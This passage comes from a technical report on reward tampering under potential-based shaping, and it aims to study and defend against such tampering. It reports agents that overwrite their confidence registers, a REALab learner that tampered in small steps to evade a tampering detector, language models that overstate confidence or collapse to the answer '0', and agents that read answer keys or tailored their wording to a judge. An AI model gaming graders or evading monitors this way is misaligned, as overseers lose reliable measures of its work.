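1. Add the shaping term to the reward function that a current-function agent plans with. At step k, the agent scores each imagined move as γΦₖ(next) − Φₖ(current), where Φₖ is the potential function it has now. Rewriting the code of Φ does not affect these scores, so there is no longer a direct path from the action through the code to the bonus.
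2. The same function now supplies the arrival and departure values throughout the plan. In the earlier two-state exploit, the agent profited by changing the scale of Φ between entering and leaving a state. If it scores the whole round trip at a scale of 1, it gains 0.9 on entry and loses a discounted 0.9 on leaving, so the trip is worth nothing.
3. The agent can still gain by changing the inputs to Φₖ. If Φₖ reads the confidence register, a plan that overwrites the register gets a higher imagined potential. To remove this path, the agent must calculate its imagined beliefs by applying its present update rule to the observations it expects. Overwriting the register provides no evidence, so it leaves those beliefs unchanged.
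4. One path remains, through the agent's later choices. By analogy with Claim 8, an agent that foresees those choices may protect its update rule from change. By analogy with Claim 9, one that plans as if the rule will never change has no reason to do so.

The pipe robot's plans show the difference. It starts with a belief of 0.5 and a potential of −1 bit (figures derived here):

| Plan | Potential the robot would receive | Potential used to score the plan |
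|---|---|---|
| Take one honest reading | −0.72 | −0.72 |
| Treat the sensor as 99 percent accurate, then take a reading | −0.08 | −0.72 |
| Write zero over the entropy figure | 0 | −1 |
| Rewrite Φ to return 100 | 100 | −1 |
| Hold the sensor under a tap, with an update rule that ignores the tap | −0.72 | −0.72 |

The last plan gets the same score as an honest reading because the mistake is already in the current update rule. Planning with that rule keeps the agent from replacing it with a worse one, but doesn't correct the mistake.

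The fourth step also differs between rewards and potentials. A new reward function may give the agent's later self a different goal, but a new potential leaves its optimal policies unchanged if the bonuses cancel. An agent that foresees its later choices therefore has little reason to stop the designers from improving Φ. It may still resist a new update rule, because that rule also guides its real decisions. For example, if the robot believes its sensor is 80 percent accurate, it might block a rule that assumes 60 percent so that its later self doesn't waste time on extra readings (derived here).

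The extension assumes that Φ takes a clean belief as input. A neural network stores its knowledge as numbers, and Φ might score some settings of those numbers as certain even though they represent no knowledge. A potential that measures certainty is especially vulnerable because it rewards sharp beliefs, and a wrong belief can be as sharp as a correct one. The agent also has to plan with an explicit model, which the A2C, DQN and PPO learners in the earlier shaping experiments do not do. Designers of such systems would have to change how the training code computes the potential.

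### Computing the potential elsewhere

A separate program, called a tracker, could compute its own belief and potential from a protected log of the agent's actions and observations. If the pipe robot overwrites its own memory, update rule or entropy figure, the tracker's potential stays the same. The click-prediction model similarly replaces something the agent can influence with a separate calculation.

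The robot can still put the sensor under a tap, which raises the tracker's potential unless the log records this action and the tracker accounts for it.

Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent has less reason to corrupt observations that it also needs itself, so giving the tracker its own sensor may be less safe than having it share the agent's. In the earlier valve task, spoiling a shared sensor would lower the robot's expected reward by 2.7, whereas spoiling the tracker's separate sensor would not lower it (derived here).

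The tracker also measures what the robot could know from the log, which may differ from what it does know. If the robot forgets a reading, the tracker still counts it, so the robot gets no bonus for learning the same thing again. This prevents the robot from collecting repeated bonuses by forgetting, but it also removes any encouragement to recover knowledge it needs.

Everitt and colleagues describe another option, in which the agent predicts which reward function it would have had if it had followed a fixed, safe reference policy, then pursues that function. In the grid, the safe policy is to walk to the user and stay there. The agent can predict that the user would have corrected its reward function, so it gathers diamonds even if it never visits the user.

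For a potential, the reference policy should determine the update rule and Φ, but the observations should come from the actual run. If the observations also came from the reference run, the agent's actions would not affect the bonus, so the bonus could not guide learning. Suppose the pipe robot skips a calibration that would have lowered its sensor's assumed accuracy from 80 to 70 percent. The reference policy attends the calibration, so the code still uses 70 percent, and one reading raises the potential to −0.88 instead of −0.72 (derived here).

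This approach relies on a model that predicts what would have happened under the reference policy. An agent that can corrupt the model or its data can change the potential. The agent may also ignore a legitimate correction if the designers would not have made it under the reference policy. Everitt and colleagues warn that the agent may have an incentive to find out what would have happened, perhaps by undesirable means.

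The third option is to compute the potential from the full history. Everitt and colleagues show that if a deterministic policy reliably does the task, a reward function over histories can avoid input tampering by rewarding the agent only while it follows that policy. In the fake-diamond grid, the agent would receive rewards only if it took one step up, moved right and then stopped. They acknowledge that this is impractical because it would usually be easier to program the policy directly.

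A potential over histories cannot use the same method to punish tampering. Suppose Φ drops from 0.2 to −100 once the history contains a forgery. With γ = 0.9, the agent loses 90.2 immediately but then gains 10 at every later step, for a discounted total of 90. It ends up with −0.2, the same as if it had not forged anything (derived here). The cancellation that keeps the agent from gaining by forgery also cancels the penalty, so designers have to put any lasting penalty in the real reward.

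The three options therefore protect different parts of the chain (derived here):

| Source of the potential | What it protects | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tracker with a protected log | Memory, update rule, uncertainty estimate and Φ | The sensor, and the tracker itself |
| Rules that a reference policy would have produced | Update rule and Φ | The sensor, the stored readings, and the model of the reference run |
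| Fixed function of the full history | Memory and beliefs, if the record is complete | The sensor, the record, and the code of Φ |

All three also need to store each arrival value and subtract that same value on departure.

### Do trained agents pursue their reward?

Diagrams show what an agent would gain by tampering, but not that training produces an agent that seeks this gain. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that training usually does not produce such an agent, at least with policy-gradient methods, which make actions more or less likely according to the rewards that follow. Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward.

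One of the essay's examples is a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each reward strengthens whatever computations led the robot to do this, and those computations are probably about rubbish. If the robot later discovers the button, it has no particular reason to press it. It may even avoid pressing it, because that would train the robot to care about the button, and more rubbish would stay on the floor.

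Turner argues that selecting for agents that get high rewards need not produce agents that aim for reward, because training selects equally for anything that always accompanies the reward, such as putting rubbish in bins. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce people whose main aim is to maximise it. Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the highest reward, but they require it to explore far more thoroughly than a real agent could.

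Shaping bonuses fit this view well. Turner cites reward shaping as the most prominent counterexample to the idea that reward represents how good each outcome is. Designers reward the pipe robot for certainty so that it will take readings, and it may simply learn a habit of taking them. A robot that had learned only this habit wouldn't falsify its entropy figure, even where the bonus meant that doing so would increase its reward (derived here).

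The argument does not cover an agent that explicitly searches for high reward. One contributor to the online discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* gives the example of AlphaZero, a game-playing program that looks ahead and chooses moves by how likely they are to lead to a win. The signal-maximising agents in the earlier calculations plan in a similar way.

Another contributor argues that even a policy-gradient method can train an agent that pursues reward. Suppose one of two levers gives a reward, and the levers sometimes swap. A simple network that receives no inputs learns to pull the left lever and keeps pulling it after a swap. A recurrent network that receives its past rewards as inputs can learn to switch levers after about five failures, and it still switches once its weights are fixed. A training method that does no planning can therefore produce a network that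 adapts its behaviour to the rewards it receives.

Lidayan and colleagues trained a network of this kind in their bandit experiment. Its inputs included the payouts but not the shaping bonuses, so it could adapt when the paying arm changed but could not directly detect a change in the bonuses. Including the bonuses in an agent's inputs makes it easier for the agent to learn to pursue them (derived here).

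The lever example does not settle the dispute, because the agent receives a high number exactly when it pulls the right lever. An agent that wants to pull the right lever and one that wants a high number would act alike until they could forge the number.

Turner did not analyse language models, which are trained on large amounts of text before reinforcement learning. They may already have concepts of rewards and graders, so reinforcement learning could strengthen reasoning about them from the start. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) found that versions of OpenAI's o3 model without safety training increasingly followed what they believed their grader rewarded. This contradicts the idea that training leaves a model indifferent to the source of its reward. But the paper defines reward-seeking more broadly than Turner does, and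 includes models that use beliefs about the grader to achieve some other goal.

### Tampering without a plan

An agent can also learn to tamper without wanting reward or knowing what a reward is. Turner accepts that if an agent pressed the reward button by accident early in training, it would become more likely to press it again. He advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent can foresee what pressing it would do.

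The same thing can happen with a potential, even if the bonuses cancel exactly. Many policy-gradient learners use a critic, which estimates future reward, to judge each action soon after it happens. Suppose γ = 0.9 and an agent accidentally overwrites the 0.2 in its confidence register with 1.0. Its bonus on that step is 0.7, compared with −0.02 for leaving the register alone.

If the critic's input includes the register, the critic can learn that future bonuses are worth −1.0 when the register holds 1.0 and −0.2 when it holds 0.2. Overwriting the register is then worth 0.7 − 0.9 × 1.0 = −0.2, and leaving it alone is worth −0.02 − 0.9 × 0.2 = −0.2, so training favours neither. If the input doesn't include the register, the critic predicts the same future bonuses either way, and overwriting appears better by 0.72. The later deductions still arrive, but the learner attributes them to whatever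 the agent is doing at the time (derived here).

Tampering can reinforce itself. For a simple policy with two choices, the average push towards overwriting the register is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the agent overwrites it. The push is about 25 times as strong at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.01 (derived here), so tampering may be rare for a long time and then quickly become common.

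*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) distinguishes the policy that training eventually settles on from the direction each update pushes the agent. The invariance theorem concerns which policies are best and does not guarantee that each update moves the agent towards one of them.

Experiments on learned tampering used REALab, a simulated 3D world where feedback reaches the agent through objects it can move. The distance between two blocks represents the feedback, so pushing a block changes the number the agent receives. In the main task, the agent should collect small apples worth 1 each, then unlock a door to a large apple worth 10.

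An ordinary reinforcement learner tampered in 78 percent of episodes and collected an average true reward of 1.0. An agent that received its rewards through a secure channel collected 14.8 and disturbed the blocks in 6 percent of episodes. When a neural network trained to detect tampering was used to penalise the ordinary learner and stop suspicious episodes, the learner began to move each block a little at a time. It tampered in 84 percent of episodes, and in 46 percent it did so without triggering the detector.

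Other agents learned from a supervisor's approval of each action, with no credit for what happened later. They tampered in 26 or 18 percent of episodes, depending on the algorithm, after coming across the blocks while collecting apples. They had no incentive to look for the blocks, but training still reinforced tampering when it immediately raised their feedback.

Decoupled approval removes this reinforcement by asking the supervisor about a different action from the one the agent takes. The agent draws both actions independently from its policy and learns only from the supervisor's answer about the action it didn't take. If the agent pushes a block, the false feedback applies to an unrelated action and, on average, favours no particular action. Tampering fell to 12 percent with one algorithm and to 6 percent with the other. The agent trained with the second algorithm matched the agent with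 the secure channel and collected a true reward of 13.7.

The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the feedback for every action. If the agent could raise the feedback only for answers about pushing blocks, decoupling would not remove the incentive to tamper. The supervisor must also understand the long-term effects of each action, since the agent considers only immediate approval. In these experiments, the supervisor was a network trained with the true rewards.

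Agents may also fail to tamper because they never discover how. *REALab* (2020) reports that when the blocks were too far away, the agent did not explore enough to learn that tampering was possible. Likewise, an agent with a hard-to-reach confidence register could train for a long time without overwriting it, and still learn to do so after overwriting it once by accident.

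## What trained systems show

Most agents trained so far have been small networks in grids and simple games. Language models come closer to an agent that can edit its own potential, because training code often computes their beliefs from text they wrote themselves. Since 2025, researchers have rewarded language models for changes in their beliefs, for their confidence and for the quality of their notes.

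### Rewards for believing the right answer

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, trained models to answer questions by searching the web. After each search, the code adds the correct answer to the conversation and calculates the probability the model assigns to that answer. The reward for that turn is the change in this probability, or in its logarithm in the version that worked best, so a fall gives a negative reward. On the last turn, the reward is instead a score for how closely the words of the model's answer match the correct one.

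The table gives average scores out of 100 on seven sets of questions, for two sizes of the Qwen2.5 model.

| Reward during training | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 32.3 | 51.9 |
| Change in belief only | 34.6 | 53.5 |
| Both | 48.9 | 60.2 |

Training on belief alone did not collapse, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the models were not exploiting this reward. A simpler explanation may be that the reward was almost the same as the task. Without discounting, the changes in belief add up to the last belief minus the first, and nothing later subtracts the last one. The model therefore earned reward for finishing its search with a high probability on the correct answer (derived here, before any rescaling of the rewards). A potential left over at the end does little harm if the model can raise it only by finding the answer.

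The model may have other ways to raise the measured belief, because the code reads it from the model in training and includes the model's own reasoning in the conversation. The model cannot aim at the correct answer without knowing it, but it can overstate its confidence. Suppose it is choosing between two answers and is correctly 60 percent sure of one. If it writes as though it were certain, the average probability on the correct answer rises from 0.52 to 0.60, so a reward based on probability encourages overstatement. With logarithms, claiming 99 percent confidence lowers the average score by about 1.2, because confident mistakes are penalized heavily (derived here). The larger model scored 60.2 with logarithms and 59.4 with probabilities. The researchers attribute the difference to numerical stability and did not test whether the model overstated its confidence.

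To check the quality of the reasoning, the researchers took questions that models trained with and without the belief reward had both answered correctly, removed the final answers, and asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to infer them from the reasoning. For the larger models, it succeeded on 92.0 percent with the belief reward and 89.0 percent without. This suggests that the models trained with the belief reward produced more informative reasoning, although reasoning that merely asserted the right answer would also have passed.

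The reward depends on the answer key, so a faulty key distorts it. For a training question about who wrote *Childhood*, the key listed Leo Tolstoy. The model found a book of that title by Nathalie Sarraute and lost 0.81 in reward for it. The full method did worse than training on final answers alone on 3.6 percent of test questions, which Wang and colleagues attribute mainly to ambiguous questions like this one.

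The method also rescales its rewards, which disturbs the cancellation. The model attempts each question 16 times, and the code subtracts the group's average reward from each turn's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If the average is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.2, a search that changes nothing receives a reward of -0.5. Two attempts that reach the same belief then get different totals if one took more searches (derived here). *TACO* gives this kind of rescaling as one reason it does not claim invariance for its whole training process.

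### Gains without losses

In *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026) trained models to play Twenty Questions. The model asks yes-or-no questions to find a secret word, and a second model answers. After each answer, the code reads the probability that the first model gives to the secret word. In the best version, the model receives a reward equal to a tenth of any rise in the logarithm of this probability, with no penalty for falls. It also receives a reward for finding the word and penalties for redundant questions and long games.

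A 4-billion-parameter model trained with the belief reward found the word in 33.7 percent of games, compared with 24.4 percent for one trained without it. For 1.7-billion-parameter models, the figures were 24.8 and 16.5 percent. These are real improvements because the test counts correct guesses, not beliefs.

As with other bonuses that don't penalize losses, a model could in principle collect this one repeatedly. It would earn 0.23 each time its belief in the secret word dropped from 0.1 to 0.01 and then recovered (derived here). The trained models seem not to have done this, as they repeated fewer questions and finished sooner. But they had little chance to gain from it, because they did not know the secret word, had only 20 turns and were penalized for redundant questions.

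Auzina and colleagues found that penalizing falls in belief made training worse, because large negative rewards swamped the reward for finding the word. Using a lagged copy of the model as a reference also made training worse. Training collapsed when they raised the weight on the belief reward from 0.1 to 0.5 or more.

However, penalizing drops in belief could not have made the rewards cancel in this method, because each turn gets credit for its own change in belief and for the final result, but not for later changes in belief. If one question raises the belief and the next lowers it, the drop counts only against the second question (derived here). The model therefore learns as if its planning horizon for belief rewards were one turn.

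### Reading the belief from a frozen copy

*TIPS* (Xie, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to training a language model with a potential over its own beliefs. Its model also answers questions by searching. The potential is the logarithm of the probability that a frozen copy of the model would answer correctly after reading the conversation so far. The reward for each turn is the change in this potential, multiplied by a scale α, so it is negative when the potential falls. Each turn also gets credit for all later rewards, without discounting.

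The code replaces the frozen copy with a newer one every 200 training steps, but never during an attempt, so each arrival value equals the next departure value. The argument for invariance also requires the last potential to be zero. Because the logarithm of a probability is negative, this gives the model a final shaping reward, which is larger when its last belief was lower. At α = 0.2, this reward is 0.60 after a belief of 0.05 and 0.02 after a belief of 0.9. Without it, the model would keep the credit for whatever belief it ended with (derived here).

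The 7-billion-parameter model gave exactly the right answer to 41.7 percent of questions with shaping, compared with 37.3 percent without it. The researchers also tried rewarding only new highs in the potential and ignoring falls. That version scored 35.2 percent, worse than no shaping, while the comparable version that penalized falls scored 40.9 percent. The researchers suggest that the falls carried useful information about bad searches.

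They also argue that rewarding only new highs preserves the best policy. Their sum includes the highest potential the attempt reaches, which they treat as independent of the model's actions within a turn. But what the model searches for affects how high the potential goes, so this term can favour one policy over another (derived here).

The two studies thus reach different conclusions about whether to penalize drops in potential. A likely reason is that Xie and colleagues let later losses reduce the credit for earlier turns, while the Twenty Questions method did not. The tasks, learning algorithms and reward scales also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

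A frozen copy protects the scorer's weights but not the text it reads. The model in training can still bluff, or list many candidate answers, which may raise the probability the copy gives to those answers. *CIGPO* (2026) also reads beliefs from a frozen model, whereas *A²TGPO* (2026) still reads them from the model in training. Both still base the score on the correct answer.

When Xie and colleagues replaced the frozen copy with a different language model, which made the scorer more independent, the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 41.7 percent to 30.0 or 29.0 percent, depending on the replacement. Both replacements were at least as good at the task. They conclude that a scorer helps only if the same evidence is useful to it and to the model in training.

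The scale of the rewards also mattered. When the average belief reward was between 0.3 and 1.0 per turn, the relative improvement over no shaping shrank from 11.9 to 3.1 percent for this model, and another model did worse than it did without shaping. Multiplying a potential by a constant does not change which policy is best, so these failures must come from noisier learning or from rewards that did not fully cancel (derived here).

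### Confidence with no answer key

In other experiments, nobody supplies a correct answer, and the model earns reward for being confident or for agreeing with itself. *No Free Lunch* (2025) points out that the usual measures of confidence all reflect how much the model concentrates its probability on a few outputs. One of them, self-certainty, measures how far the model's probabilities for each next token differ from a uniform spread over the vocabulary, so it is high when nearly all the probability falls on one token.

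A model can raise its self-certainty by solving problems it understands or by writing predictable text. *Two is better than one* (2026) used self-certainty, calculated from the model being trained, as the only reward. The model ended up giving templated answers of about 100 tokens.

*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) compared two ways of training on self-certainty. One adjusted the model's weights directly to increase self-certainty, and accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. The other used self-certainty only to decide which of the model's answers to reinforce, and the paper reported stable training. But *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) found that the second method also deteriorated after early gains on all three models it tested. On two of them, self-certainty kept rising while accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell to zero.

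The early gains are probably real. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) interprets gains from low-entropy rewards as the result of drawing out abilities the model already had. Confidence is a reasonable guide to correctness before training, but becomes a worse one as training selects for confidence itself.

Majority voting has a similar problem. The model answers a question many times, and each answer earns reward if it matches the most common one. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training on this reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, whether or not it is correct. If a model starts out giving the right answer 40 percent of the time and one wrong answer 60 percent of the time, it will learn to always give the wrong answer.

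*From the Inside Out* (2026) observed this pressure in a model trained on competition mathematics. Its answers came to agree with one another faster than when the researchers trained it on the correct answers, but its accuracy did not improve to match.

The model can also make its answers agree by giving the same one to every question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) shows two examples from a model trained on science questions, one about how much sugar to dissolve in water and the other about the top speed of a wheel. The model worked out the correct answer to each in its reasoning, then gave "0" as its final answer and received full reward.

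*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) explains why this happens. A change to the model that helps on one problem is reinforced only by that problem, but a change that pushes every answer towards the same value is reinforced by all of them, so it grows faster when there are more problems. The paper cites a finding that training was stable on up to 128 problems, but models trained on 512 or more consistently exploited the reward. In its own experiments, removing the shared direction of change prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. Models that started out confident never collapsed.

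Majority voting can sometimes replace a check against correct answers, and *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) explains when. Wrong votes do less damage when they push the model in unrelated directions than when they all push it the same way.

All of these rewards are raw bonuses. If the designers instead used confidence as a potential, with a frozen scorer, no discounting and a final value of zero, a short template and a careful solution would earn the same total bonus (derived here). The collapses are therefore good evidence of pressure to inflate confidence, but they do not test whether using confidence as a potential removes that pressure.

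### Notes that the model writes for itself

In the experiments above, the code inferred the model's beliefs from its probabilities. In *ABBEL* (Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025), models write their beliefs down in a summary. At each step, the model reads its previous summary, its last action and the result, and writes a new summary. It then chooses its next action from the new summary alone.

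Before any training, the researchers tested three leading models of the time using summaries in place of the full history. Success rates were often lower than with the full history. The summaries left things out, contained reasoning errors and sometimes recorded events that had never happened. Nobody had rewarded the models for these false entries, so a false entry in a model's notes is not by itself evidence of tampering.

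The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter model and graded its summaries in two ways. In a code-breaking game, a program used the true history to work out which digits were still possible in each position. A summary scored 1 if it listed exactly those digits and 0 otherwise. Wrong guesses per game fell from 10.8 without grading to 9.0 with it, compared with 9.7 for a model that could see the full history. The model's peak memory use also fell. A summary can score 1 only if it is accurate or if it fools the separate language model that reads it.

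The second task was to ask a simulated user what program they wanted and then write it. The model in training did the grading, and the score was the log-probability it gave to the user's last reply after reading the previous summary, its own question and the new summary. The share of tests that its programs passed rose from 45.5 to 47.9 percent, a difference of about 1.3 standard errors, which could easily be chance. The share of tasks with every test passed rose from 31.4 to 35.6 percent, or about 2.2 standard errors. Both standard-error figures were calculated for this report.

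A model could earn a high grade of the second kind by copying the user's reply word for word into its summary. The graded summaries were longer on average, and peak memory use rose by 43 percent. Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues interpret the extra length as useful information. The better results on complete tasks support this interpretation, but copying could also explain some of the added length.

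Neither grade is a potential difference, so the model keeps the grade even if it later deletes the information. The training method still removes the reward for forgetting something to relearn it, because it compares each summary only with others written from the same previous summary, and the grade affects only the writing of that summary. A model that left something out earlier therefore gets no credit for making the next improvement larger (derived here).

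*Rewarding Beliefs, Not Actions* (2026) also has agents write explicit beliefs, and scores how consistent those beliefs are with the agents' later actions. This scoring doesn't require knowing the truth at every step. But the agent controls both its written beliefs and its actions, so it could make them agree while both are wrong.

### Agents that reach the grader

Agents that can use computers have more direct ways to influence their scores. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes software agents that improved themselves in a loop, with automatic tests and a language model as judge. Some of the agents found and read the answer key. The researchers discovered this because the tests accidentally included a case that no honest agent could pass, and these agents passed it.

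Another agent changed its wording to suit the judge. The judge accepted 80.0 percent of its explanations, up from 23.1 percent, while the agent's precision in finding software defects did not change. It broke no rules and needed no access to the judge's code. The cases show that current agents can find ways to raise their scores both through the grader's files and through what the grader reads, although these scores were not potentials either.

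### An experiment that would isolate tampering

None of these experiments isolates tampering with a potential. Xie and colleagues used a potential that the model's writing could influence, as did Tang and colleagues with their note-writing model, but neither group gave the model a way to raise the potential dishonestly and then compared the results with and without cancellation. The agents in the bandit and Mountain Car experiments could not edit their potentials. The agents in the grid of rocks and diamonds and in REALab could tamper only with a reward function or with feedback.

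A small experiment could fill the gap. Its design and figures are derived in this report. An agent plays five-step episodes of a simple task with γ = 0.9. It has a confidence register that starts each episode at 0.2 and affects only the potential. The agent can write any number from 0 to 1 to it just before the code reads the arrival value, and again before the next step begins. Writing takes no time, so it does not delay the task.

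The researchers would vary two things. The code would either store each arrival value and subtract it on the next step, or read the register again for the departure value. It would also either set the last potential to zero or leave it in place. The theory predicts a different result for each combination:

| Departure value | Last potential | Most the agent can gain by editing | Predicted behaviour |
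|---|---|---|---|
| Stored | Zero | 0 | No consistent preference for any value |
| Stored | Left in place | 0.47 | Writes 1.0 before the last reading |
| Read again | Zero | 3.10 | Writes 1.0 before each arrival and 0 before each departure |
| Read again | Left in place | 3.57 | Does the same, and also finishes at 1.0 |

If agents in the first row never raised the register, they might have failed to discover how. A comparison group should therefore receive the register's value as a raw bonus at every step. Those agents could gain 3.28 by keeping the register at 1.0. If they don't learn to do so, the result in the first row is uninformative.

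The researchers could then subtract a small amount of real reward for each edit, to distinguish an agent that is indifferent to editing from one that benefits from it. In the first row, even a tiny penalty should stop the editing, because the agent gains nothing by editing. In the second row, the agent should keep making its last edit until the penalty exceeds 0.72, the amount that edit adds to the bonus on that step.

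The researchers should also test the learning algorithm, because a critic without access to the register may reinforce edits even when they gain nothing. They should run each combination both with and without that access. If agents in the first row edit only when the critic lacks access, the fault is in how they learn, not in the bonuses. If they keep editing when the critic has access and each edit carries a penalty, either the learning has another fault or the analysis has missed a way for edits to increase reward.

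The same design would work for a language model that writes a confidence figure after each search, provided that every attempt has the same number of turns and the code rescales all the rewards in a group together. Subtracting the group average would then lower every attempt's total by the same amount and leave their ranking unchanged. Each turn would also need credit for all later bonuses, since otherwise the model would never learn that the code takes back the reward for an inflated figure.
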